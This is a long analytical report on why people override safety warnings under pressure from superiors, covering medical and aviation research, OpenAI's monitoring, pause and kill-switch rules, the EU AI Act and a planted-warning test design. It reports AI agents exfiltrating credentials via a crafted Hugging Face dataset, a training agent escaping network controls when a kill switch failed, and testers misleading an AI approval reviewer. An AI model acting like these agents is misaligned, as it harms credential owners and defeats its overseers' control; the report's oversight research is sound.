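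Hospitals have long asked two nurses to check high-risk medicines, but the checks are often not independent. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving more than 5,000 doses in an Australian children's hospital. When the rules required a double check, the nurses nearly always did one, but the first nurse usually told the second what the answer should be. Compulsory double checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors. An earlier study by Gerry Armitage (2008), based partly on interviews with hospital staff in England, found that double checks fail partly because staff defer to authority and partly because each checker feels less responsible when somebody else is checking too.

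This evidence concerns medicines rather than automated warnings, but the same problem is likely whenever one checker is senior to the other. An engineer who decides after the lead may agree as a formality, and one who decides first may approve because they know what the lead wants. The second approver should therefore come from outside the lead's chain of command, look at the evidence rather than a summary of it, and record a decision before learning the first person's. Milgram's experiment in which two experimenters disagreed gives some reason to expect that such an approver would help.

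The second approver could also be another AI system, which has no career to protect. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex at OpenAI, 720 needed approval because they went beyond Codex's sandbox. An AI reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and asked the user about the other three. In separate tests with synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent had overstepped, for instance by weakening security settings.

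But someone's authority can still influence an AI reviewer. The Codex reviewer considers the user's intentions and approves some risky actions if the user has explicitly asked for them. If a lead tells the engineer to request the deletion, the reviewer may treat the request as a reason to allow it. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they caution against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

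### The default when no one is sure

Someone has to decide whether work continues while people investigate a warning. If it continues until somebody proves the danger is real, a lead who wants to keep working can get their way by doing nothing. Pausing work until somebody shows that the warning is false makes the lead produce evidence.

In August 2026, OpenAI adopted the cautious default for its most severe alerts. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

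The monitoring covers evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It covers all tool use by Astra, a more capable model. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

In the terms of the override calculation, pausing costs less on average than continuing when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which gives:

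*p* > *F*/(*M* + *F*)

With *M* = 20 and *F* = 1, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. A lead who wants to continue would have to show that the chance of danger is below 5%, so a pause could be justified even if nineteen in twenty such alerts were false. If continuing could do 1,000 times as much harm as a needless pause, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and OpenAI's demand for conclusive evidence looks reasonable.

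But an AI agent can do a lot in 30 minutes. On 11 July, agents uploaded a specially made dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35, and three minutes later it made a server reveal secret credentials. By 05:04, 29 minutes after the upload, the credentials were on the agents' message board. OpenAI also allows itself up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after its monitoring detects the activity, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses anything.

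The rule also leaves room for pressure from people in authority. A team that doesn't want to stop can declare the alert false in the twenty-ninth minute, and the person best able to argue that the alert is false may be a researcher whose experiment is at stake. The staff who advised letting the run continue on 27 June might have given the same advice under the new rule if they thought the agents' activity was harmless. To guard against this, the organisation could require the team to record its evidence that the alert was false.

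In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out further changes, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises in Japanese. If a monitor detects that a frontier model in the research environment has reached the internet, the system now stops the work automatically as well as paging security staff, so the stop doesn't depend on a person deciding in time. A central "Control Room" can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researchers wrote no stop function into their program. If the Control Room fails, the output stops too.

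An incident on 20 September shows why the stopping mechanism matters as much as the rule. An agent in training found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. That is five times the limit in the August rule, if the alert was severe enough for the rule to apply. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, so the delay doesn't show that anybody argued for continuing.

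### Putting reasons on record

In 47 American primary-care practices, Daniella Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested a stricter requirement than the one-click reasons that many prescribing systems accept. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a condition that antibiotics don't help, such as a cold, the software prompted the clinician for a written justification. The text went into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If the clinician wrote nothing, the software noted in the record that no justification had been given, unless the clinician cancelled the order.

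Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of the relevant visits in practices with the prompt, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices. After adjustment, the researchers attributed a fall of 7 percentage points to the prompt (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). A simple before-and-after comparison can overstate the effect of such a rule, since inappropriate prescribing also fell considerably in the control practices. Most of the benefit had disappeared a year after the researchers turned the prompts off, so lasting improvement seems to depend on keeping them on.

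The trial is good evidence that people override less often when they must explain themselves to others, but weaker evidence that they choose better which warnings to override. The researchers chose conditions for which antibiotics are rarely appropriate, so nearly every order the prompt discouraged was inappropriate. If a monitor's warnings are mostly false, requiring an explanation could also discourage sound overrides.

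No superior took part in the trial, and when one is involved, it may matter a great deal who reads the justification. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999), reviewing experiments on accountability, found that people who must justify themselves to an audience whose views they know tend to adopt those views, but think more self-critically when they don't know what the audience wants to hear. If only the lead reads the engineer's reasons, a rule meant to encourage care might increase deference. It would be better if someone with no stake in the deadline read them, and if a lead who gave the instruction also wrote a justification, so that the log showed both names.

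A useful justification contains something another person can check, such as "both databases hold 2,310,442 records" rather than "low risk." It can also include the conditions under which the reasoning would fail. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says that when it releases a model, it documents why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions in which that justification might no longer hold. An engineer could do the same in one sentence by noting that the deletion is safe only if no customer has added records since the count.

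Some decisions justify a much longer document, written before work continues. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, an organised argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called this an aspiration that it could not yet meet rigorously. However, someone who has spent weeks arguing in a long document that a project is safe may be reluctant to take a new warning seriously.

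### Keeping override authority away from whoever gains

Even an honest lead will find it hard to weigh a warning fairly when they are also responsible for finishing on time. The simplest remedy is to give override authority to someone whose success doesn't depend on the deadline.

Trębacz and colleagues separate the roles in software for a similar reason. OpenAI trains its coding agent to complete the user's task, which gives the agent an incentive to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. The reviewer is therefore a separate agent whose only job is to decide whether the action should run.

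The drawback of separation is that an outsider usually knows less about the work and takes longer to reach. The child-protection teams that outperformed their algorithm did so partly because they knew things it left out. An organisation can keep that knowledge by letting the lead present evidence but not make the decision. It can also choose the decision-maker according to the time available, since a board committee can consider a release over several weeks but can't respond to an urgent alert overnight.

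OpenAI divides its decisions roughly in this way:

| Who | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Paged responders | Safety, security and research staff | May end an experiment after a severe alert |
| Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety leaders | Assesses models and safeguards, and makes recommendations |
| Executives | Chief executive or a delegate | Accept remaining risks and approve releases |
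| Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company | Oversees safety decisions, and can require changes or halt a release |

The company's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which governs the most serious risks from its models, has the executives decide after the safety advisers make a recommendation. The people responsible for the company's commercial success can therefore proceed against a warning from its safety experts. Gaube and colleagues caution that oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. On the smaller matter of disclosing incidents, any employee can propose a disclosure, and the advisers make the final decision if staff disagree.

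The board committee is the main check on the executives. In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that many other times its requests for more information had delayed a model before final review. He also said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by members of two advocacy groups that monitor OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony and calls it encouraging.

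This is better evidence than a written policy, because Kolter was describing, under oath, delays that had happened. But the public doesn't know which models were delayed, for how long, or what the committee was worried about. If the executives were happy to wait, the delays show little about whether the committee could resist the executives. Still, asking for more data seems to be a useful way to stop something, since it doesn't require accusing anyone of being reckless.

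There are also doubts about the committee's independence. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the foundation who did not also sit on the company's board, although OpenAI had agreed to name a second by late October. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had its own staff. The groups behind the report had campaigned on the restructuring and are not neutral, but they base these points on public records. On safety matters, the company's directors must consider only its mission and not shareholders' financial interests, but they can't consider a warning that nobody has passed on to them. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the alert of 27 June before the attack on Hugging Face.

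### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include many systems used in education, asylum and criminal justice, and safety components of some regulated products. The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A company's monitor for coding agents would probably not count as high-risk unless it was part of such a system.

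Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the legislative history doesn't explain why.

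The Act has no matching provision about people who wrongly dismiss a system's warnings out of distrust, fatigue or fear of a superior. A provider could therefore satisfy this clause with training that only encourages people to doubt the system. Other parts of Article 14 may help a little. They require that overseers be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and interpret its output correctly, and someone who understands how often a warning is true has less reason to dismiss it automatically.

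Authority pressure also arises within the organisation that uses the system (the deployer), which is outside the provider's control. Laux and Ruschemeier make this criticism of the rule on automation bias, which requires the provider to enable awareness of the bias even though it appears in the deployer's organisation. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But an engineer may formally have all three and still expect trouble for stopping the lead's project.

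A ban on undue dismissal would be hard to enforce because a regulator would need to know what the right decision was, and for many decisions nobody does. Automation bias is hard to prove for much the same reason. A badly drafted ban could also push people into obeying false warnings. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards being written to accompany the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI. Those standards could also cover dismissal as well as over-reliance, and require deployers to show who can overrule an overseer.

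The Act does require a second approver in one case, when a system remotely identifies a person from biometric data such as a face. Under Article 14, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider this requirement disproportionate. The rule guards against acting on a false match, so it adds a check on following the system but none on overriding it.

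These duties do not apply yet because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the Act's listed areas of use, such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

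## Helping junior staff hold to a warning

An engineer who can stop the deletion or call an independent approver may still say nothing when the lead wants to go ahead. Airlines and hospitals have spent decades training junior staff to speak up in such situations. Trials of that training measure whether people challenge a senior colleague's mistake, usually a wrong order. The trials give direct evidence about how people respond to authority, but they are only a rough guide to automated warnings because the senior colleague did not dismiss an alarm.

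### Wording a challenge

*Crew resource management* is training in how to use the knowledge of everyone in a crew, including its junior members. Airlines adopted it after accidents such as one in December 1978, when a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. Ten people died. American investigators concluded that the co-pilot and flight engineer had either not grasped how little fuel was left or not got their concern across to the captain. They recommended training junior crew to be assertive and training captains to involve them.

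In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of the training. Crews generally liked it and often behaved better in simulators afterwards, but the reviewers could not establish that it prevented accidents, which are too rare for most studies to count.

Hospitals borrowed the idea and teach set phrases that become more direct if the senior person doesn't respond. The Society of Hospital Medicine (2025) describes two such scripts. CUS stands for "concerned," "uncomfortable" and "safety," and ARCC for "ask," "request," "concern" and "chain of command." In the invented database case, the engineer might say:

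| Step | CUS | ARCC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'm concerned that the new copy is incomplete." | "Has anyone compared the record counts?" |
| 2 | "I'm uncomfortable deleting the old copy before we compare them." | "Can we keep the old copy until we've compared them?" |
| 3 | "This is a safety issue. I'm stopping the deletion." | "I'm concerned that we'll lose customers' records." |
| 4 | | "I'm calling the head of operations before we go on." |

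The early steps let the engineer raise the problem without accusing anyone. The co-pilot at Überlingen never got past the mildest one. According to the American Hospital Association's *CUS*, the script works best if everyone in the organisation recognises the words, since a lead who knows them will hear "uncomfortable" as a step towards stopping the work.

Under the *two-challenge rule* in AHRQ's *Tool*, a guide from the US government's agency for healthcare quality, staff should voice a concern at least twice if the first attempt is ignored. If the answer still isn't acceptable, they should go to a supervisor and tell the whole team that they have done so. The person they challenge must acknowledge the concern.

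The rule came from aviation, where it can be much stronger. In the US Army's version, a crew member takes over a colleague's duties if the colleague fails to respond to two challenges. A nurse usually can't take over from a surgeon and has to find someone else with authority. That works only if that person is willing to intervene, and the lead's own manager may want the database finished as much as the lead does.

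### How often juniors challenge a wrong order

*Errors During Resuscitation* (Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues, 2017) tested 48 hospital teams on a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heartbeat. Partway through, an actor playing a senior physician ordered a heart drug at the wrong dose and by the wrong method. Half of the teams (24) followed the order. Teams were more likely to follow it if they challenged it poorly or if the actor was more domineering, and the rate also differed between hospitals.

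Anaesthesia trainees did no better when a supervisor in a simulation told them to transfuse blood into a patient who had refused it under any circumstances on religious grounds. *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and colleagues, 2013) reports that most complied, and that most failed to question the order even when the researchers had set up a less hierarchical team. The patient had already refused, so the trainees didn't need to make a difficult diagnosis to know the order was wrong.

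Junior staff who object often leave the senior person to draw the conclusion. In *Facing hierarchy*, eight obstetrics residents (doctors in specialist training) dealt with a supervisor whose decision endangered a simulated mother and baby. Their strategies included simply reporting clinical facts, and selecting and arranging those facts to sway the supervisor. Someone who only reports facts can believe they spoke up, while the supervisor may not notice any disagreement.

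In a simulator study published in 1971, captains pretended to become incapacitated during the final approach, and about a quarter of the flights hit the ground because the co-pilot did not take over. Some co-pilots may not have noticed in time, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of rank. It does show why a rule specifying exactly when a junior pilot should take control could save seconds.

### What training changes, and for how long

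Trials of speaking-up training have produced mixed results. Raemer and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists in Boston to take a 50-minute workshop either before or after a simulation. The simulation included three problems worth challenging, from a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist. Those who took the workshop first did not speak up significantly more than the others about any of the three.

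A trial of that size could miss a useful effect. If training raised the share of doctors who spoke up from 50% to 70%, a trial with 35 people per group would fail to detect the difference more often than not. But *Simulation-based education to train learners to "speak up" in the clinical environment* (Oner, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) also reports no benefit, in a randomised trial of nurses on labour and postnatal wards. Nurses trained in assertiveness, CUS and the two-challenge rule scored no differently on speaking up from the other nurses.

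Other studies are more encouraging. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and colleagues, 2017) found that anaesthesia residents did better in a simulated emergency after training in how to challenge a supervisor than after general teamwork training. An earlier study by Pian-Smith and colleagues also found an improvement among anaesthetists. However, Pian-Smith's team had told participants that they would get opportunities to practise speaking up, as *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* points out, whereas staff in ordinary work get no notice that an order will be wrong.

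Practice seems to help more than lectures. *Training novice anaesthesiology trainees to speak up for patient safety* (2019) followed 22 beginners through four simulated scenarios during a week-long course. Observers who did not know which training each trainee had received scored them, and scores rose over the week. Half of the trainees also had a lecture on speaking up, which made no clear difference to their scores, although their assertive attitudes held up better at follow-up. Every trainee did the simulations, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the exercise.

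Attitudes to speaking up can differ greatly from behaviour. *Should I Say Something?* (Flier, Richards and colleagues, 2023) describes a Harvard Medical School course in which students practised CUS and the two-challenge rule on a senior doctor who was examining a patient without the interpreter the patient needed. The share who felt empowered to speak up to senior doctors rose from 15% to 39% immediately afterwards, but the gain had disappeared six months later. By then, 37 of the 39 students who answered the final survey had witnessed unprofessional conduct, and 14% of those 37 (about five people) said they had used at least one of the techniques in response.

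Only 15% of the students who took the course completed all three surveys. Keen students were probably more likely to answer, so the true share who spoke up may be even lower. The conduct they witnessed wasn't always dangerous, so staying silent was sometimes less serious than ignoring a monitor's flag would be.

Omura, Maguire and Levett-Jones (2017) reached a more favourable conclusion in their review, *The effectiveness of assertiveness communication training programs for healthcare professionals and students*. They found such training effective for nurses and medical trainees, but none of the studies they reviewed measured its direct effect on patient safety. Training looks worthwhile if staff repeatedly rehearse the specific challenge they may have to make, but a single workshop gives little reason to expect that an engineer will challenge a lead a year later.

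### The senior person's conduct

Most of this research is about making juniors braver. *Maybe I'm not that approachable* criticises it for neglecting how leaders keep people quiet. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), researchers varied the leader's behaviour. They taught 55 medical students a simple surgical task and had each assist a senior surgeon. The surgeon encouraged some students to speak up and discouraged others, then later made a mistake. Of the encouraged students, 23 of 28 (82%) spoke up, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) in the discouraged group.

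That gap of 52 percentage points is far larger than any effect in the training trials, and it came from the surgeon's manner during one operation. The anaesthesia trainees who obeyed in a less hierarchical team are a reason for caution. Another is that students who have just learned a task can recognise a mistake in it more easily than most engineers can judge a database. Still, inviting objections takes team leads little effort. A lead might say at the start of the evening, "If the monitor flags anything, tell me before we carry on, even if I'm in a hurry."

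### Authority for anyone to stop the work

*Stop-work authority* lets any worker halt a job that seems unsafe, without permission. Hospitals call it "stopping the line," a phrase from car factories. At Toyota, a worker who sees a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if they can't resolve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area. Pulling the cord is therefore a small step, and workers do it routinely.

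Everyone aboard the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had the authority to stop work, but nobody used it in time. A 2011 federal report named the failure to stop work after several hazards and warnings as a contributing cause of the blowout. Some of the crew had accepted an innocent explanation for an abnormal pressure test, so a lack of courage may not have been the problem. American offshore rules adopted in 2013 require operators to give everyone the authority to stop work and protect them from reprisals.

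The Garuda co-pilot also had the authority and the duty to take control, but did not. A company that wants its engineers to stop an AI agent would do better to copy the cord than to rely on a power that people would use only in a crisis. Its version could be a pause button that holds one command and calls a colleague.

### Sending the warning to several people

If the monitor alerts five people, the lead can't quietly dismiss the flag, and the engineer is no longer the only one who knows. But each recipient may assume that somebody else will deal with it. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students talking over an intercom heard another student apparently having a seizure. They were less likely to get help if they believed that others could hear it too:

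| People who could hear, including the participant | Participants who got help before the seizure ended | Chance that at least one person would, if all behaved this way independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

The last column is calculated, since the other listeners were recordings. It suggests that extra listeners would not have made a response more likely, because each person became less likely to respond as the group grew. Recipients who can watch each other do nothing may respond even less, as in the smoke experiment. Copying everyone also multiplies the false warnings. The database monitor's 109 flags would become 545 messages, of which 500 would be false.

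It makes more sense to send each flag to one named person who must answer it, and then to a second named person if no answer comes within a few minutes. At least one of them should work outside the project. Everyone who received the flag also needs to hear how it was resolved, as the false gun alert at Kenwood High School showed.

### Somewhere else to take it, and protection afterwards

The APSF, an American foundation for safety in anaesthesia, describes a nurse who questioned an inappropriate chemotherapy order. The oncologist rebuffed her, so she asked the department chair, who told the oncologist to use the correct treatment. The oncologist then berated her. The chair backed the nurse, reprimanded the oncologist and put him on an improvement programme, and he later apologised. The nurse prevailed because someone above the oncologist was available, agreed with her and protected her afterwards.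 This is a single success recounted at a workshop, so it does not show how often junior staff get that support.

England's National Health Service has tried to provide such a route everywhere through "Freedom to Speak Up guardians," whom staff can approach in confidence if they can't raise a concern with their managers. According to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), staff brought them more than 38,000 cases in 2024/25, up 18.6% on the year before. The Office also recorded that 3% of cases involved some detriment to the person for speaking up, and that 80% of those who gave feedback would speak up again.

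People who expected to suffer for speaking up may never have approached a guardian, so the 3% probably understates the risk. The share of anonymous cases rose to 12%. Rising numbers could mean more trust in the guardians or more problems at work, and the National Guardian's Office (2025) found that confidence in organisations to address concerns was declining. The office was due to close in June 2026, and *The future Freedom to Speak Up* (Mills & Reeve, 2026) explains that healthcare providers and NHS England would take over its duties. Guardians will then depend more on the organisations whose staff complain to them.

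A guardian also can't help much when a command is waiting to run at nine in the evening, so the company needs an outsider on call for urgent warnings. An outside reporting line is better suited to cases such as a lead who overrides flags every week, or an engineer who has suffered for stopping an override.

Staff need protection against retaliation because many keep quiet to avoid trouble later, as the surveys of intimidated pharmacists and nurses found. Garuda's promise not to punish pilots for abandoning an unsafe approach is one model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, covers more extreme cases. It forbids developers to retaliate against staff who handle the most serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars of damage. For lesser risks, such as when an engineer delays a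 project to protect customers' records, staff would need a promise from the company itself. That promise should cover false alarms raised in good faith, because most flags are false and engineers will rarely speak up if they are protected only when they are right.

### A named safety lead in teams of AI agents

Another remedy is to make one person responsible for safety across the whole project. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams made up entirely of AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude models, so the results apply to human teams only by analogy.

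In one task, a manager agent and eight coder agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but could not do both. The researchers compared how many sepsis cases their software caught with how many a single agent's software caught. In another task, agents built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation.

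Teams generally put safety second more often than a single agent did. On the sepsis task, the gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on an ordinary team, averaged over five models:

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
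| Single agent | +24.1 points | +12.4 points |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The manager made one of the coders the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file. On the sepsis task, this closed the gap on average, though unevenly across models. On the recommender task, a safety lead alone made no measurable difference, and only a safety lead combined with a written specification came reasonably close to a single agent.

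On the sepsis task, the lead succeeded, but three other arrangements didn't close the gap between single agents and teams. These were telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety, having agents review each other's work, and requiring coders to take concerns to the manager, who was also responsible for delivering the project. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software and less likely to fix a harm they had noticed. Those behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams, but they may not be the cause, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them.

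Nobody in these teams feared for a job or heard a superior dismiss a warning, so the study provides evidence about ownership of a problem but little evidence about pressure. The lead may also add less where there is a monitor, because much of the lead's value lay in getting somebody to look for harm, which a monitor already does. The pairing of responsibility with the power to act on it may carry over to people. A safety lead who can only advise the project lead has the responsibility but not the power.

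### An AI's warning as an ally

Milgram's volunteers found it much easier to stop once two peers had refused to go on. An engineer working alone at night has no peers present, but does have the monitor. The Boston anaesthetists said that uncertainty about the problem was one of the main obstacles to speaking up, and that a second opinion was among the things that helped. A warning can reduce that uncertainty and serve as the second opinion. It also lets the engineer say "the monitor has flagged this" rather than "I think you're wrong."

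The accidents suggest that warnings prompt junior staff to object but don't ensure that senior staff listen. The co-pilots at Überlingen and on the Garuda flight both objected after an alarm, but neither captain acted on the objection.

An ally probably gives more support when people trust its judgement. In a 1971 experiment by Vernon Allen and John Levine, participants judged what they saw after hearing a group give wrong answers. Without an ally, 97% went along with the group. With one ally who gave the right answer, 36% did. When that ally plainly had very poor eyesight, 64% did, which was still fewer than with no ally. A monitor whose flags are true 8% of the time may likewise give less support. The Swedish screening panels recalled far fewer women on an AI's flag than on a radiologist's, which suggests that groups discount machines further.

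The warning could also give the engineer a reason to do nothing. The monitor has raised the alarm, the lead has seen it and the log has recorded it, so the engineer may feel that the problem is being handled, as hospital staff sometimes do with double checks. None of the speaking-up trials above compared juniors whose concern was backed by an automated warning with juniors whose concern wasn't, so we can't tell from them which effect is stronger.

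The design of the warning could help a junior engineer hold to it. The flag could state a fact that the engineer can repeat to the lead, and include a prompt addressed to the engineer by name to confirm or stop, so that it is clear who is responsible for the decision. The monitor could also notify the outside approver automatically whenever anyone overrides a serious flag. The engineer would then not have to choose between confronting the lead and going behind the lead's back.

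## Testing the arrangement with planted warnings

An organisation can write good override rules and train its staff without knowing whether an engineer will stand by a correct warning when the lead wants to proceed. Planted warnings can show this, which the override log can't, because their right answers are known in advance. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 coding testers is a useful model. No organisation appears to have published a test that adds an explicit warning and a superior, so the design below is a proposal that borrows from airports, security teams and hospitals.

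### A two-by-two test

Half of the planted warnings are true and half are false. Engineers see each kind either after the lead has asked for the work to continue or without any such request. At the database company, the test could run like this:

1. Two experts from outside the project collect old flags and establish the right answer for each. They keep only flags that a careful engineer could settle from the evidence on the screen.
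2. A random draw decides which flag each engineer sees and whether the lead presses. Every flag appears in both conditions, so easier flags can't explain a difference.
3. The lead sends a fixed message, such as "I'd like this finished tonight," or a neutral one of similar length. Neither contains any facts about the databases. The lead doesn't know whether the flag is true and so can't hint at the answer.
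4. The software shows the flag during ordinary work. It records whether the engineer overrides it, stops or asks someone else, and how long the decision takes.
5. The engineer learns immediately afterwards that the flag was planted.

A neutral message doesn't remove pressure that the engineer already feels, so the comparison shows only what the stated wish adds. A message such as "No rush tonight" would give a baseline with less of that pressure. If the company also wants to know whether rank matters, it can add a condition where a colleague of equal rank sends the same request.

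The test produces four override rates. This table shows invented results for four teams, with each rate before and after the lead says they want to proceed. The last column uses the earlier override formula. It assumes that one in ten real warnings is true, that dismissing a true warning loses 20 hours, and that heeding a false one loses one hour.

| Team | True warnings overridden (*t*) | False warnings overridden (*f*) | Hours gained per warning by permitting overrides |
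|---|---|---|---|
| Judges well | 10% → 12% | 90% → 91% | 0.61 → 0.58 |
| Fatigued | 85% → 87% | 86% → 88% | −0.93 → −0.95 |
| Under authority pressure | 20% → 40% | 80% → 90% | 0.32 → 0.01 |
| Obeys the monitor | 2% → 2% | 6% → 6% | 0.01 → 0.01 |

The fatigued team overrides almost every flag, true or false, whether or not the lead asks it to. Engineers who read every flag but lacked the evidence to judge it would do the same, so the experts keep only flags that a careful engineer can judge correctly. The team under pressure distinguishes true flags from false ones well when left alone, but overrides twice as many true ones when the lead asks, which removes nearly all the benefit of allowing overrides.

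The company has to estimate the share of warnings that are true from the monitor's real flags, because the tester chose the mix of true and false warnings among the planted ones. The test also covers only engineers who give way to a lead. To learn how leads treat warnings, the company would have to plant some for them too.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose the company wants to detect a rise from 20% to 40% in overrides of true warnings, the change that erased the benefit in the table. It accepts a 5% risk of a false positive and wants 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two rates and *p̄* as their average, the number of people in each group is:

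*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

This gives 82 people per group, or 164 in all. Testing false warnings on different people would double the total. Smaller effects take far more people:

| Rise in overrides of true warnings | People per group |
|---|---|
| 20% to 60% | 23 |
| 20% to 40% | 82 |
| 20% to 30% | about 290 |

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) calculated that they needed 2,095 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. A company with a dozen engineers can therefore detect only a very large effect, unless it pools results with other companies.

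Sending each engineer more planted warnings adds less to the test than it seems to, because a person who overrides one is more likely than others to override the next. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 192,840 simulated phishing emails that a university sent to 19,341 staff. People clicked on 20.0% of emails if they had clicked on the previous one, and on 9.3% if they had not. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people rather than an effect of the earlier click.

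For yes-or-no outcomes like these, the gap is roughly the correlation *ρ* between one test and the next, here about 0.11. If every pair of a person's responses is equally correlated, *m* warnings to one person give as much information as *m*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] warnings to different people. Ten warnings to one person would then be equivalent to about five to different people, or to fewer than two if *ρ* were 0.5.

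Comparing each engineer's decisions with and without the lead's request controls for lasting differences between engineers, but an engineer who has seen one planted warning may recognise the next. Decisions by engineers who work for the same lead also aren't fully independent, so a test in a single team mostly shows how people respond to that lead.

Even if engineers wrongly override none of 100 true warnings in independent tests, the 95% upper bound on their error rate is about 3% (1 − 0.05^(1/100)). At that rate, they would have a 5% chance of getting through all 100 without an error. For the customers' records, where overrides stopped being worthwhile at about one true flag in a hundred, the company would need about 300 tests without an error to bring the upper bound down to 1%.

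### Threat images at airports

Airports have the most experience with planted warnings. Their X-ray machines add stored images of bombs, guns and knives to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags, a method called *threat image projection*. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat and learn at once whether the image was planted. If it was, they must inspect the scan again with the planted image removed. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who find too few of the planted images.

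In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. Reliability reached 0.7, enough to compare groups, with about 100 images per screener. Decisions about an individual require at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images in six months. A company that plants a few flags per engineer can therefore learn something about its teams, but it should not use the results to grade individuals.

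Screeners' scores on planted images predicted how well they found real objects. The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through in their bags, and screeners caught the item in 79% of them. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a high score overstates how many real threats a person would catch. The data also lacked a usable false-alarm rate. The company can avoid this gap by planting false warnings as well as true ones.

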